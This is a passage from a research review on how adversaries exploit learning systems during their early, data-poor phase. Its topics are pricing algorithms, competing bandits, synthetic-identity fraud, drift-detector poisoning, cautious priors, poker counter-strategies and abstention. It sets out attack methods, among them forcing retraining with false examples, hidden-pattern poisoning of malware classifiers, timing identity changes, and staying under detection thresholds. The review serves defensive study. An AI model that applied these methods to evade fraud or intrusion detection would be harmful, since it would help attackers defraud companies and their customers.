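The penalty also hurts the seller when a refusal is honest, because the seller then spends r rounds offering a price that is too high, so the search should cause few refusals. Mohri and Muñoz Medina used a search method by Kleinberg and Leighton that raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then searches between the last accepted price and the refused one in much smaller steps. The step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256 of the full price range, and so on. In a million rounds, the buyer refuses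 at most six different prices.

For a given γ below 1, this reduces strategic regret to the order of log T × log log T. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) describes an algorithm called PRRFES that reduces it further to log log T, the best possible rate even with an honest buyer. PRRFES can return to higher prices after a refusal, so a lie doesn't lower the price permanently. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, log T × log log T is about 36, and log log T is about 2.6. These figures leave out constants, which must become large as γ approaches 1.

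In *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, Drutsa (2019) achieved the same rate with several bidders. In each round, the seller deals with only one bidder by setting a prohibitively high minimum price for all the others.

### Recent work on strategic buyers

Many sellers set prices using what customers report about themselves. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an algorithm that treats these reports as true keeps losing revenue at a steady rate. More data doesn't help, because buyers adjust their reports to the pricing rule. One remedy is to include test rounds in which the price doesn't depend on the reports, so buyers have no reason to misreport, and to correct for the expected distortion in the other rounds. The correction requires knowing how costly misreporting is for buyers. A method in *SALE* (2026) instead estimates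 the distortion by comparing what returning buyers report in the two kinds of rounds.

Huh and Kandasamy's algorithm learns only from a secret random selection of rounds and occasionally sets a random price. The secrecy limits how much any one bid can affect later prices, and with the random prices, a buyer who bids low may immediately miss a good purchase. The guarantee covers several buyers at once, but only if they all discount the future. Computing time also rises so steeply with the desired accuracy that the method looks impractical for now.

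### Losing customers by exploring

A firm that tries out new versions of its service gives some customers a worse one. If they leave, the firm loses revenue and data to learn from. *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) models this with two firms that each run a bandit algorithm. Customers arrive one at a time and choose a firm, and each firm sees only its own customers' results. The customers know which algorithms the firms use, but not how earlier customers fared.

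Suppose every customer picks the firm with the better expected service. If one firm always uses the option that looks best so far (a greedy algorithm) and the other tries a different option to explore, the exploring firm loses every customer from then on. Its expected service is worse at that moment, and without customers it gets no data to help it improve. The only equilibrium is for both firms to be greedy, although a greedy algorithm can get stuck on a poor option forever.

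The result changes if some customers choose a firm at random. The exploring firm then keeps learning, and if its algorithm is sufficiently better, it eventually wins all the other customers. Even so, a rival can beat any exploring algorithm by copying it and making the greedy choice slightly more often.

Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Competing Bandits*, added simulations in which customers choose the firm with the better average result over its last 100 customers. In one comparison, one firm was greedy and the other explored by Thompson sampling. Both had ten options, and each served some customers without competition before the two competed for 2,000 more. The table gives the exploring firm's average share of those 2,000:

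| Success rates of the ten options | After 20 customers each | After 250 each | After 500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, nine at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Exploring was a disadvantage only if competition began early and some options were very bad. In the top left case, all 2,000 customers went to the same firm in at least half of the runs.

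### When an early lead lasts

Aridor and colleagues also gave one firm a head start of 200 customers. While it was alone, it could explore without losing customers to a rival, and Thompson sampling was its best choice. With the success rates in the table's first row, a greedy newcomer won 12% of customers, and a newcomer that also used Thompson sampling won 0.3%.

The head start gave the first firm both data and a reputation. In the simulation, the greedy newcomer won 15% when the first firm kept only its data and 34% when it kept only its reputation, so the data mattered more. The two advantages were about equal when the first firm was greedy.

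An early lead fades if the trailing firm keeps getting customers and has the better algorithm. When 10% of customers chose at random, the exploring firm from the top left case won 43% of the first 2,000 customers, 66% of the first 5,000 and 76% of the first 10,000. Without random customers, its share stayed at about 30%.

The firms in these simulations compete only on quality, as free services do. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a firm with a paid service might keep its early customers by charging them less.

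### Slower learning between rival sellers

Two sellers can also profit from the adjustment of each other's pricing algorithms. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses firms whose algorithms start with mostly high prices and always end up at a low, competitive price. The firms choose only how fast their algorithms learn, and they count the profit made during learning.

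In one example, each firm earns 8 when both charge the high price and loses 1 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Cutting the price gains a firm 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one. Each algorithm moves faster when the gain is larger, so a firm that cuts its price quickly also speeds up its rival and shortens the profitable period. If the rival's learning rate is 1, the firm's best rate is about 0.91. If cutting the price instead gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, faster learning is always better. These results are purely theoretical and cover only two possible prices.

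### Evidence from real markets

A 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, cited by both Amin and colleagues and Mohri and Muñoz Medina, found that advertisers bid strategically in search-engine auctions. This is decent evidence that real buyers try to influence prices, but it doesn't show that they target an algorithm's early learning.

Amazon's Project Nessie is the best-known case of a firm accused of exploiting rivals' pricing systems. In a complaint reported by Insurance Journal (2023), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other online shops tracked its prices, and raised prices on products where it expected them to follow. The FTC alleges that this brought in over $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, according to Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026). Amazon says that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes"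 the tool, that it was meant to keep price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company stopped using it years ago. Even if the allegations are true, Nessie relied on rivals responding predictably, not on their systems being new.

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most analyses of pricing by reinforcement learning, a type of trial-and-error learning, are still academic. One likely reason is cost, since *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that the long exploration common in simulations would bankrupt many real firms or get their managers fired. Firms that use such algorithms probably train them on past data or in simulations first, which would give buyers and rivals less time to exploit the algorithms' early exploration.

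None of these studies tests AI shopping agents. Such agents could make strategic refusals easier, because software can turn down an offer and check again the next day with almost no effort. But an agent could keep refusing only as long as its user was willing to wait for the purchase.

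## New identities and forced resets

An adversary who exploits a system's inexperience usually loses that advantage once the system has learned. The adversary can regain it by returning under a new identity or by making the system discard what it has learned.

### Dues for newcomers

People who can freely change their names can escape a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the consequences in a model of an online community. In each round, players are paired at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the extortion experiments. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point, and defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

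If players have to keep their names, a simple rule can sustain cooperation: defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperate with everyone else. The rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can defect and return in the next round under a new name with a clean record. A harsher rule, under which everyone defects forever after a single defection, would deter this, but one mistake or one malicious player would then end all cooperation.

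Under a more durable rule, newcomers cooperate, but established players defect against them with a probability of about 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). For α = 0.1, which means that players stay for ten rounds on average, this is about 58%. That is just enough to deter cheating, because a player who defects gains 1 point immediately but can expect to lose 1 point by coming back as a newcomer.

Honest newcomers pay the same dues as returning cheats. With α = 0.1, they lose about 1.05 points in their first round. Someone who stays for ten rounds recovers about half of this by defecting against later newcomers, while someone who leaves after one round recovers nothing. The average payoff is

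1 − α/(2 − α)

or about 0.95 points per round, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable rule can do noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

They also cite a 1998 newspaper report on an online support group for parents of premature babies, with about 400 members. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

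### New-account and synthetic-identity fraud

New-account fraud means opening an account with stolen, altered or invented identity details. According to Javelin Strategy & Research's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026), it affected 5.4 million people in the United States in 2025, up 31% from 2024, and losses rose 13% to $7 billion. Several companies that sell payment or identity services sponsored the study. New-account fraud was the only type of fraud in the study whose losses rose. But account takeover, in which a criminal uses an existing customer's account, still cost more than twice as much, and an account with a history is often worth more to a criminal than a new one.

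The *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) from TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells fraud detection, uses data from its clients around the world. In 2025, 8.3% of attempts to create an account looked fraudulent, compared with 4.3% of login attempts and 2.8% of attempted financial transactions. In financial services, however, transactions had the highest rate, at 6.1%. These rates count suspected rather than confirmed fraud, and they depend on how strict each company is. If companies are more suspicious of newcomers, that alone would raise the figure for new accounts.

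A synthetic identity mixes real and invented details, such as a valid Social Security number and a false name. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* covers a study by Mitek Systems, which sells identity checks, and the research firm Datos Insights. The study estimates that US losses on unsecured credit from such identities rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025. It projects more than $3.1 billion for 2026, according to CFO Dive. The Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* mentions industry estimates of $20 billion to $40 billion a year. Those estimates may cover more kinds of fraud, but a tenfold gap suggests that the total is not well known.

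None of these figures measures how much fraud happens in an early window. Fraudsters often build up synthetic identities, like the credit profiles mentioned at the start, before using them to commit fraud, and by then the lender has plenty of misleading data on those identities.

Fraudsters can also clear a record without changing identity. Digital Transactions describes credit washing, in which they falsely claim to be victims of identity fraud to get negative entries removed from a credit history. They can then reuse the same synthetic identity.

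### How often it pays to change identity

A simple calculation shows how the price of an identity affects an attacker's profit. It is an illustration with arbitrary units, not a published result. Suppose that m steps with one identity yield c√m, so that each step brings in less than the one before as the system learns. Each new identity costs k. The attacker's average profit per step is

(c√m − k) / m

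This is highest at m = 4k²/c², where it equals c²/(4k). With c = 1 and k = 2, the attacker should change identity every 16 steps and makes 0.125 per step. Over 10,000 steps, the totals are roughly:

| Cost of an identity (k) | Best number of steps per identity | Profit per step | Total profit when changing identity | Total profit with one identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.125 | 1,250 | 98 |
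| 4 | 64 | 0.0625 | 625 | 96 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 0.0125 | 125 | 80 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 | 50 |

The attacker's total profit grows in proportion to time with new identities, but only with the square root of time without them. Doubling the entry cost halves the profit, while an honest user pays that cost only once.

The halving depends on the square root. If an identity instead earns 1 per step for ten steps before the system blocks it, the profit per step is 1 − k/10. Raising the cost k from 2 to 4 then lowers the profit only from 0.8 to 0.6, but raising k to 10 ends the attack.

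The calculation also assumes that the system learns nothing from one identity that helps it with the next. If it does learn, c falls, and halving c cuts the profit per step to a quarter. Finally, the calculation assumes that the attacker uses one identity at a time. Someone who can run thousands at once has plenty of steps, so the entry cost limits the total much less.

Technology can also lower k. TransUnion argues that one person with AI-generated identities and an AI agent that fills in forms can now do the work of a ten-person fraud ring. In the table, cutting the cost from 20 to 2 raises the attacker's profit tenfold.

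### How systems lose what they have learned

Many systems are designed to discard old information. The Coinbase detector described at the start reads at most 15 of a user's recent payments, so after 15 ordinary purchases an earlier suspicious payment is no longer in the list. Retraining can have a similar effect. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes intrusion detectors that retrain from scratch as new batches of data arrive. If an old attack doesn't appear in the new data, the retrained model may not recognise it, which would let an attacker use it again.

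Continual learning methods are meant to preserve old knowledge while a model learns new tasks, but an attacker can interfere with them. In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) made models forget earlier tasks by adding carefully computed noise to training data. The attacker needed the model's current parameters and the data for its latest task, but none of the older data. *PACOL* (2023) describes a more selective attack that makes a model forget one chosen task while its performance on the others may seem unaffected. Both are laboratory results, and an outsider would probably not have access to a model's parameters.

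An attacker may be able to make the defender's old knowledge useless by switching to a new method, without making the defender forget anything. In the earlier example from Valizadeh and van Dijk, each switch to an unfamiliar method would give the attacker about 200 more moves before the defender started blocking. Defenders can force resets too. The same paper mentions renewing cryptographic keys at regular intervals, which pushes attackers back to their starting point.

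### Provoking false drift alarms

Some systems retrain only when a drift detector raises an alarm. This saves effort while nothing is changing, but an attacker who can set off the alarm can choose when the system retrains. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares alarm-triggered retraining with regular retraining and with no retraining.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, explain how an attacker can force a system to replace its model. Many drift detectors first give a warning, which prompts the system to save recent examples and train a new model on them in the background. If an alarm follows, the new model replaces the old one. An attacker who sends a coherent set of false examples can therefore trigger the alarm and also supply much of the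 new model's training data. If people label only some of the examples, the attack also wastes their time, because the false examples look new and worth checking.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, with 1 million to 9.6 million examples each. They paired each detector with the same type of classifier, a decision tree that updates itself. The attack inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 examples each, at most 2.5% of any stream. As the number of false patterns rose, the classifier became worse than random guessing with all five detectors. Randomly mislabeling up to a quarter of the examples did less damage.

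The effect is surprisingly large for so little data. The study measured accuracy but didn't count alarms, so its results can't show how much of the harm came from unnecessary resets and how much came directly from the false examples. It also assumed an attacker who knows the real data well enough to imitate it.

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector held up much better. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the incoming data and treats a change in the trend of its errors as a sign of drift. During training, it gives less weight to extreme examples and switches off inputs that look corrupted. On the paper's robustness score, it got 0.60 to 0.90 against the false patterns, while the standard detectors got 0.17 to 0.74. (Korycki and Krawczyk treat higher scores as better, although the formula they print for the score implies the opposite.)

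A more recent study did count alarms. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned the training data of five online learners that detect attacks on connected devices, either by changing labels or by adding noise to the measurements. A drift detector called EDDM, which looks at the distance between a model's errors, raised this many alarms:

| Learner | No poisoning (two runs) | 40% of labels changed | All labels changed | Noise in 40% of samples | Noise in all samples |
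|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 and 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 and 0 | 15 | 10 | 24 | 0 |
| Streaming random patches | 2 and 13 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13 and 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 and 13 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Only the results for leveraging bagging fit the idea that poisoning triggers alarms, and even those alarms disappeared when every sample contained noise. For streaming random patches, the two runs without poisoning differed by 11 alarms, so many of the other differences could be due to chance. Before poisoning, three of the learners scored exactly the same as a model that gives every sample the most common label, so they are a poor test of that idea.

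Nwokoye and colleagues found almost no alarms that coincided with a poisoned sample, and none when they changed labels. That result is hard to interpret because, when every label in the training data is wrong, any alarm during training must coincide with a poisoned sample. The attack was also random, whereas Korycki and Krawczyk's false examples formed consistent patterns, so the study is weak evidence that a deliberate attempt to provoke alarms would fail.

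Drift detectors can also let poisoned data in without a false alarm. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a company that retrains its malware classifier on the samples its drift detector ranks as most unusual. The attacker uploads harmless programs containing a hidden pattern to a platform where the company collects samples. Analysts correctly label them harmless, but the classifier may learn to treat anything with that pattern as harmless, including malware. Some attacks that worked against the classifier worked poorly against the drift detector, which makes the combination harder to beat. The experiments assumed that every sample added in retraining came from the attacker.

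Keeping the old model can limit the damage from a false alarm. Korycki and Krawczyk mention that systems can store models of earlier patterns to recover faster when those patterns return, and after a false alarm the old pattern still holds. Making the detector less sensitive is riskier, because common detectors already miss some kinds of drift, as *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows. With the scheduled restarts described earlier, an attacker at least can't choose when the system resets.

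### Making new identities harder to get

Entry fees act directly on k. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee wastes nothing by itself, because the money goes to someone else, whereas a slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But a fee that is trivial for one person can be prohibitive for another. In their example, α is again 0.1 and each point of the fee hurts wealthy players only a hundredth as much as poor ones. To stop wealthy players from cheating and coming back, the fee has to be about 111 points. Poor players earn only about 10 points during an average stay, so they would never join.

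Lasting identifiers avoid this problem. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue each person one pseudonym per community, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. They compare the cryptography to signing a sealed envelope. The user puts a letter with the chosen pseudonym and a sheet of carbon paper inside, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The user then shows the community the signed letter as proof.

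People could still join under ordinary names, but others would distrust them, so honest users would have good reason to choose lasting pseudonyms. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without excluding poor players. In practice, the intermediary needs a reliable way to check who is applying, because someone with ten convincing synthetic identities could get ten lasting pseudonyms.

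A company can also try to recognise people who come back. Tax and colleagues describe grouping related payments and using graphs to connect accounts that share an internet or e-mail address. In the illustrative calculation, if the company blocks half of an attacker's new identities before they earn anything, each usable one costs twice as much and the profit halves. Honest users pay no fee, but some share an internet address with a fraudster, and Tax and colleagues warn that a false positive can mean a cancelled purchase or a disabled account. Attackers can also avoid some links easily. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay carried a user's feedback over to a new name, but that users could register again with a new e-mail address.

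Linking identities and using lasting identifiers both reduce privacy. Véliz, in *Online Masquerade*, notes that anonymity protects people who might suffer for what they say, but that wrongdoers often abuse it. Friedman and Resnick say that support groups for people with AIDS, for example, couldn't function without some guarantee of anonymity. Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms hide a person's real name, but other people can still connect everything done under the same one. If one pseudonym covers many websites, a cheat has fewer places to start again, but someone in a discussion group about education may not want the other members to know what they said in one about politics.

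## Cautious starting assumptions

When an adversary returns under a new name or forces a reset, the system reverts to its default settings for newcomers. Designers can choose safe defaults and let the system move away from them only as evidence accumulates. This limits the harm from early false data, but it also slows learning.

### How much to rely on new data

Many systems combine the default with new data in the same way:

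estimate = w × (average of the observations) + (1 − w) × default

w = n / (n + s)

Here n is the number of observations and s is the strength of the prior, meaning the number of imaginary observations the default counts as. When n equals s, the data and the default count equally. The Beta(1, 19) prior for merchants has s = 20. Mixing training statistics into an image model's normalisation follows the same rule.

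Suppose that a detector estimates how many files a new employee downloads per day. Colleagues in the same role average 20, so that is the default, but this employee's work requires 40. In the honest case, the employee downloads 40 files every day. In the other case, the employee plans to steal data and downloads 200 files on each of the first five days, so that large downloads will look normal later, then 40 a day. The detector's estimates are:

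| Days observed | Honest, s = 2 | Honest, s = 20 | Five false days, s = 2 | Five false days, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.3 | 24.0 | 148.6 | 56.0 |
| 50 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 54.6 | 45.7 |

The strong prior keeps the estimate much closer to the truth after the five days of false data. But with honest data, the strong prior takes 50 days to reach the estimate that the weak prior reaches in five, the same tenfold delay as in the merchant example.

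The protection also weakens over time. The false days add 800/(n + s) files to the estimate, so the strong prior cuts the distortion by 72% after five days but by only 26% after 50. If an attacker keeps supplying false data, that data will eventually outweigh any fixed prior.

If all data were honest, the best s would be the variance of one account's observations divided by the variance of true averages across accounts. For example, if an employee's daily downloads have a standard deviation of 30 and employees' averages have a standard deviation of 10, s should be 900/100 = 9. The risk of false data is a reason to set s higher.

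With a hierarchical prior, the system estimates the default and its strength from the records of many accounts. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), a paper on airline demand, derives the same kind of weight for rare events. A route with no recorded demand still gets a forecast above zero, because the forecast uses data from the rest of the network. Similarly, a merchant with no fraud in its first few payments wouldn't get an estimated fraud rate of zero.

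Experiments partly support the idea that a strong prior helps against poisoning. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) found that an informative prior made a model more robust to an attacker who deletes or duplicates records, though the attacks still shifted the estimates considerably. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that Bayesian decisions can be "surprisingly easy to flip". These findings are compatible because a small shift in an estimate can change a decision if the estimate was already close to the threshold.

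### Data-biased responses in poker

A poker program may have hundreds of observations of an opponent's first bet but none of how the opponent handles a long exchange of raises. A single level of trust in the whole model would be too low for the first situation or too high for the second. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, therefore set the level separately for each situation. Their algorithm, the data-biased response, has five steps:

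1. Record games in which both players' cards are visible. For each situation I in which the opponent has to act, count the observations, n(I), and how often the opponent chose each action.
2. Build a model of the opponent from these frequencies. If the opponent raised in three out of four cases, the model raises 75% of the time.
3. Set the confidence in the model for each situation, for example P(I) = Pmax × n(I)/(n(I) + s), where Pmax is a cap between 0 and 1.
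4. Define a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability P(I) and can otherwise do anything.
5. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game and play the program's side of it.

In that equilibrium, the opponent uses any freedom to do the program as much harm as possible. Suppose the opponent has folded all four times the program has observed it in some situation, with s = 1 and Pmax = 1. The confidence is 4/5, so the program prepares for an opponent who folds there 80% of the time and makes the most damaging choice the other 20%. In a situation with no observations, the confidence is zero and the program prepares for the worst case. After 99 observations, it relies almost completely on its model of the opponent.

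Johanson and Bowling also proved that, with Pmax = 1, this rule gives the best guaranteed result over all priors that have strength up to s and treat each situation independently, so the program doesn't have to guess which of these priors is right. The priors are Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta distribution to more than two actions.

### Results with limited data

Johanson and Bowling tested the algorithm on two-player limit Texas Hold'em. They grouped similar cards to reduce the game to 6.45 billion states. The opponent was a program that played slightly too aggressively. A perfect counter-strategy could win 28 millibets (thousandths of a bet) per game against it.

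They compared the algorithm with their earlier method, the restricted Nash response, which uses the same level of confidence in its opponent model everywhere. Where there are no observations, that model assumes the opponent calls. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising the confidence made the method's strategies easier to exploit and less profitable, and they could do worse than an equilibrium strategy.

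Data-biased responses performed well with every amount of data tested, from 100 games to a million. In this test, confidence rose linearly with the number of observations and reached its maximum at ten. With only 100 or 1,000 games, the program lacked information about the opponent and gained very little from its model, but it also became only marginally more exploitable as long as Pmax was below 1. The default prevented the losses that the older method suffered with so little data.

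When the program was set to full confidence in its model after one observation of a situation, it did well against the model but worse against the real opponent. Requiring ten observations for full confidence avoided this, as did setting confidence by the formula in step 3 with s = 1.

The test was easier than a real match in that the opponent never changed strategy and the program had studied it beforehand with all the cards face up. The method also has to solve the whole game, which *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) notes is impossible for larger games.

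Li and Huang have since shown that the way a program combines the default with the model affects how much it can lose. In Leduc hold'em, they compared two programs that modeled the opponent the same way and relied on the model half the time. One chose at random before each hand between its equilibrium strategy and a best response to the model. The other used a data-biased response, which allows for errors in the model at every decision. They won similar amounts, 0.227 and 0.193 chips per hand more than equilibrium play. But a perfect opponent could have won up to 2.04 chips per hand from the first program and only 0.143 from the second. A best response to a slightly wrong model can be an extreme strategy, and playing it even half the time leaves the program easy to exploit.

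### Where the default comes from

An equilibrium strategy is a natural default in a two-player zero-sum game, but most other systems have no comparable default. A fraud detector that treated everyone as a fraudster would refuse every new customer, so designers usually start from the record of similar users. For Sentinel's user baselines, Microsoft also uses the whole organisation's record.

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a login monitor, developed at Wells Fargo, that uses the n/(n + s) rule explicitly. It pulls each new user's baseline towards the baseline for the user's role. It also excludes suspicious logins from the baseline until someone has reviewed them, which makes it harder for an intruder's logins to be treated as normal.

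They tested a reduced version on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a red team, a group of authorised testers. The prior had a strength of 3. The monitor scored each user's activity day by day, and its AUC was 0.734, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the features that compare users with their peers raised the AUC to 0.769, and counting only the new computers each user connected to gave 0.761.

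This is a poor result for peer comparison, but it isn't decisive. Only 60 of the 13,102 daily records contained attacks, so the differences could be due to chance. The data didn't include job roles, so Ghantasala and colleagues had to form peer groups from patterns of activity. They also didn't test the monitor without the prior, so the prior's own effect is unknown.

Evidence from payment data is more encouraging. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Visa that adds weekly records of behaviour to existing fraud detectors without retraining them. The system sorts millions of merchants into 56 groups. For a merchant it has never seen, it uses the record of a broader group based on type of business. A new cruise line, for example, gets the record for airlines and cruises.

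Fang and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve for four detectors, first on past data and then in live use. On payments where the system had to use the broader group, such as those at new merchants, the added records produced an average relative improvement of 3.30% in the first period and 3.64% in the second. The average relative improvements for all payments were about 3.1% and 3.0%, so the method worked at least as well when it had to use the broader group. Some of the gain comes from the card's own history rather than from the merchant's group.

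A pretrained model can also supply the default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), on predicting consumers' choices, explains that such models pull each person's estimate towards a general pattern, much as a hierarchical prior does. They can make well-calibrated predictions from a single observed choice. But nobody can read the prior directly from the model, so an operator would have to test the model to find out whether its default is safe.

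A newly installed intrusion detector may have no similar users to learn from. *ProvAgent* (2026), which describes a detector that learns a separate profile for each identity, suggests generating normal activity in an isolated test environment or reusing profiles from similar networks.

### Attacks on a known default

Knowing a system's default strategy doesn't help an opponent if that strategy is an exact equilibrium. In one of Li and Huang's tests, the opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then deviated sharply. This delayed the program's response, but it kept playing its own equilibrium strategy in the meantime, so it missed only potential winnings. An approximate equilibrium is less safe because an opponent who knows it can look for its flaws.

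An attacker can use a default based on similar users to work out how much activity will pass as normal. If the download detector raises an alarm at three times its estimate and the default is 20 files a day, anyone who takes over a new account can download almost 60 on the first day without setting it off.

A strong prior also keeps this allowance in place longer. Suppose an employee downloads only two files a day. After 50 days, the estimate is 2.7 with s = 2 and 7.1 with s = 20, so the alarm thresholds are about 8 and 21 files. An intruder who takes over the account at that point can steal more than twice as much per day under the strong prior, even though the strong prior did better against false data.

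Imitating a group is probably easier than imitating a particular person. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, note that fraudsters may know how customers behave in general but seldom know the history of a stolen card. They cite evidence that most fraudsters don't adapt their first fraud on a card to the cardholder's habits. A card's history can therefore expose a payment that looks ordinary for the group. In one of Fang and colleagues' cases, a fraudulent money transfer looked ordinary for its type of merchant but was very unusual for the card. The system caught it after the original detector had missed it.

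A new account has no history for a detector to compare against. In *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) simulated 280 attacks on cloud accounts in which the intruder watched a user for 72 hours and then copied the user's habits. Their detector missed 45 of the attacks, all in the user's first seven days. This fits the idea that imitation works best while an account is new, but it is weak evidence about real intruders because the researchers generated both the normal activity and the attacks.

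Attackers can get past the defence by imitating the group when the harmful act is within the group's normal range, such as a modest purchase on a stolen card. Imitation doesn't work if the attacker needs to do something unusual for everyone in the group, such as copying an entire customer database. Attackers may also be able to choose their group. For example, if merchants describe their own business, a fraudster can pick a category where large payments are common.

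An attacker with several accounts could also change the default. If two of 20 accounts in a group download 200 files a day and the others download 20, the group's average rises to 38, but its median stays at 20. Small groups are the most vulnerable, especially where new identities are easy to create.

### When the default is wrong

A wrong default lengthens the early window even if nobody attacks. By the n/(n + s) rule, closing 90% of the gap between the default and the truth takes 9 × s observations, or 18 for s = 2 and 180 for s = 20. The strong, wrong priors in the Kuhn poker experiments lengthened the window in this way. An attacker who acts during those 180 observations benefits from the caution. For an intrusion detector, the delay is at least temporary.

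A bandit algorithm, which learns only about the options it chooses, can do worse. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the loss from a confidently wrong prior. In its example, a clinic chooses among eight doses of a chemotherapy drug, and the prior gives 80% of the weight to a dose that is wrong for the patient. The right dose succeeds 20 percentage points more often. For a broad class of algorithms, identifying it with 99% confidence takes the equivalent of at least 30 inferior choices. The bound is about 20 if all eight doses start with equal weight and about 40 if the wrong dose starts with 99%.

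Actual algorithms can lose much more than this minimum. In simulations of Thompson sampling, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) found that the loss from a poor prior grew in proportion to 1/√p, where p is the weight the prior gives to the truth. Lowering p from 25% to 1% would make the loss five times as large.

Small errors in the prior matter less, at least in short runs. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that a wrong prior lowers the expected reward of Thompson sampling by at most on the order of εH², ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of rounds and ε measures how far the prior is from the correct one. This is reassuring for a system that learns its prior from many similar users and then deals with each new one only briefly.

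In the worst case, the system never recovers. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example where safe options have an average reward of 1/2 and some risky ones have an average of 3/4. The wrong prior makes a high reward from a risky option seem so unlikely that Thompson sampling will probably never try one. It then earns 1/4 less per round, on average, than the better risky options would give, and this continues indefinitely. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) describes the same danger whenever a prior gives the best option too little chance of being the best. Designers can reduce the risk by making the system try every option occasionally, although some of those choices will be inferior.

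## Abstaining and limiting exposure until enough data arrives

An adaptive system that lacks data about a new context can abstain, which means declining to decide or passing the case to a person or a further check. This differs from a cautious default, under which the system still decides every case. The system can also limit how much money or access a newcomer gets. Both measures reduce losses before the system has adjusted, but attackers can exploit abstention too.

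### When abstaining is worth its cost

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough. El-Yaniv and Wiener called this selective classification, according to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025). Evaluating such a system requires both the share of cases it answers and its error rate on those cases, since a system that never answers makes no errors. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets eight wrong, it answers 80% of cases with an error rate of 1%.

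Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rule for a system that knows the true probabilities, which is to abstain when the expected loss from its best answer is higher than the loss from abstaining. If there are two possible answers and every error has a loss of 1, the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time. *ATRO* (2020) points out that abstaining therefore never helps when its loss is 1/2 or more.

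Suppose a payment system loses $200 when it approves a fraudulent $200 payment and $20 when it refuses an honest one, and that a manual check costs $5 and is always correct. If the probability of fraud is p, approving costs 200p on average and refusing costs 20(1 − p). A check is cheaper than either when p is between 2.5% and 75%. With the Beta(1, 19) prior from the earlier examples, a new merchant starts at 5%, so the system checks its payments. After 20 honest payments, the estimate falls to 2.5% and the checks can stop. With the stronger Beta(10, 190) prior, the checks continue for 200 payments.

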